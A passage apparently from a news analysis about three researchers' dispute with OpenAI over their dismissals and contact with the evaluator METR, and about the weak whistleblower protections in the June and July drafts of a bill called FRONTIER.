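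The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company may reasonably limit what employees tell outsiders about its models, even evaluators it has invited in. But independent evaluation works badly if staff are afraid to volunteer what the official documents leave out. The June draft would have given auditors access to unredacted records, but it would have protected employees only when they reported a violation of federal law. The July version of FRONTIER had no whistleblower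 protections at all. Neither would clearly have protected a researcher who told an evaluator about a danger that broke no law.
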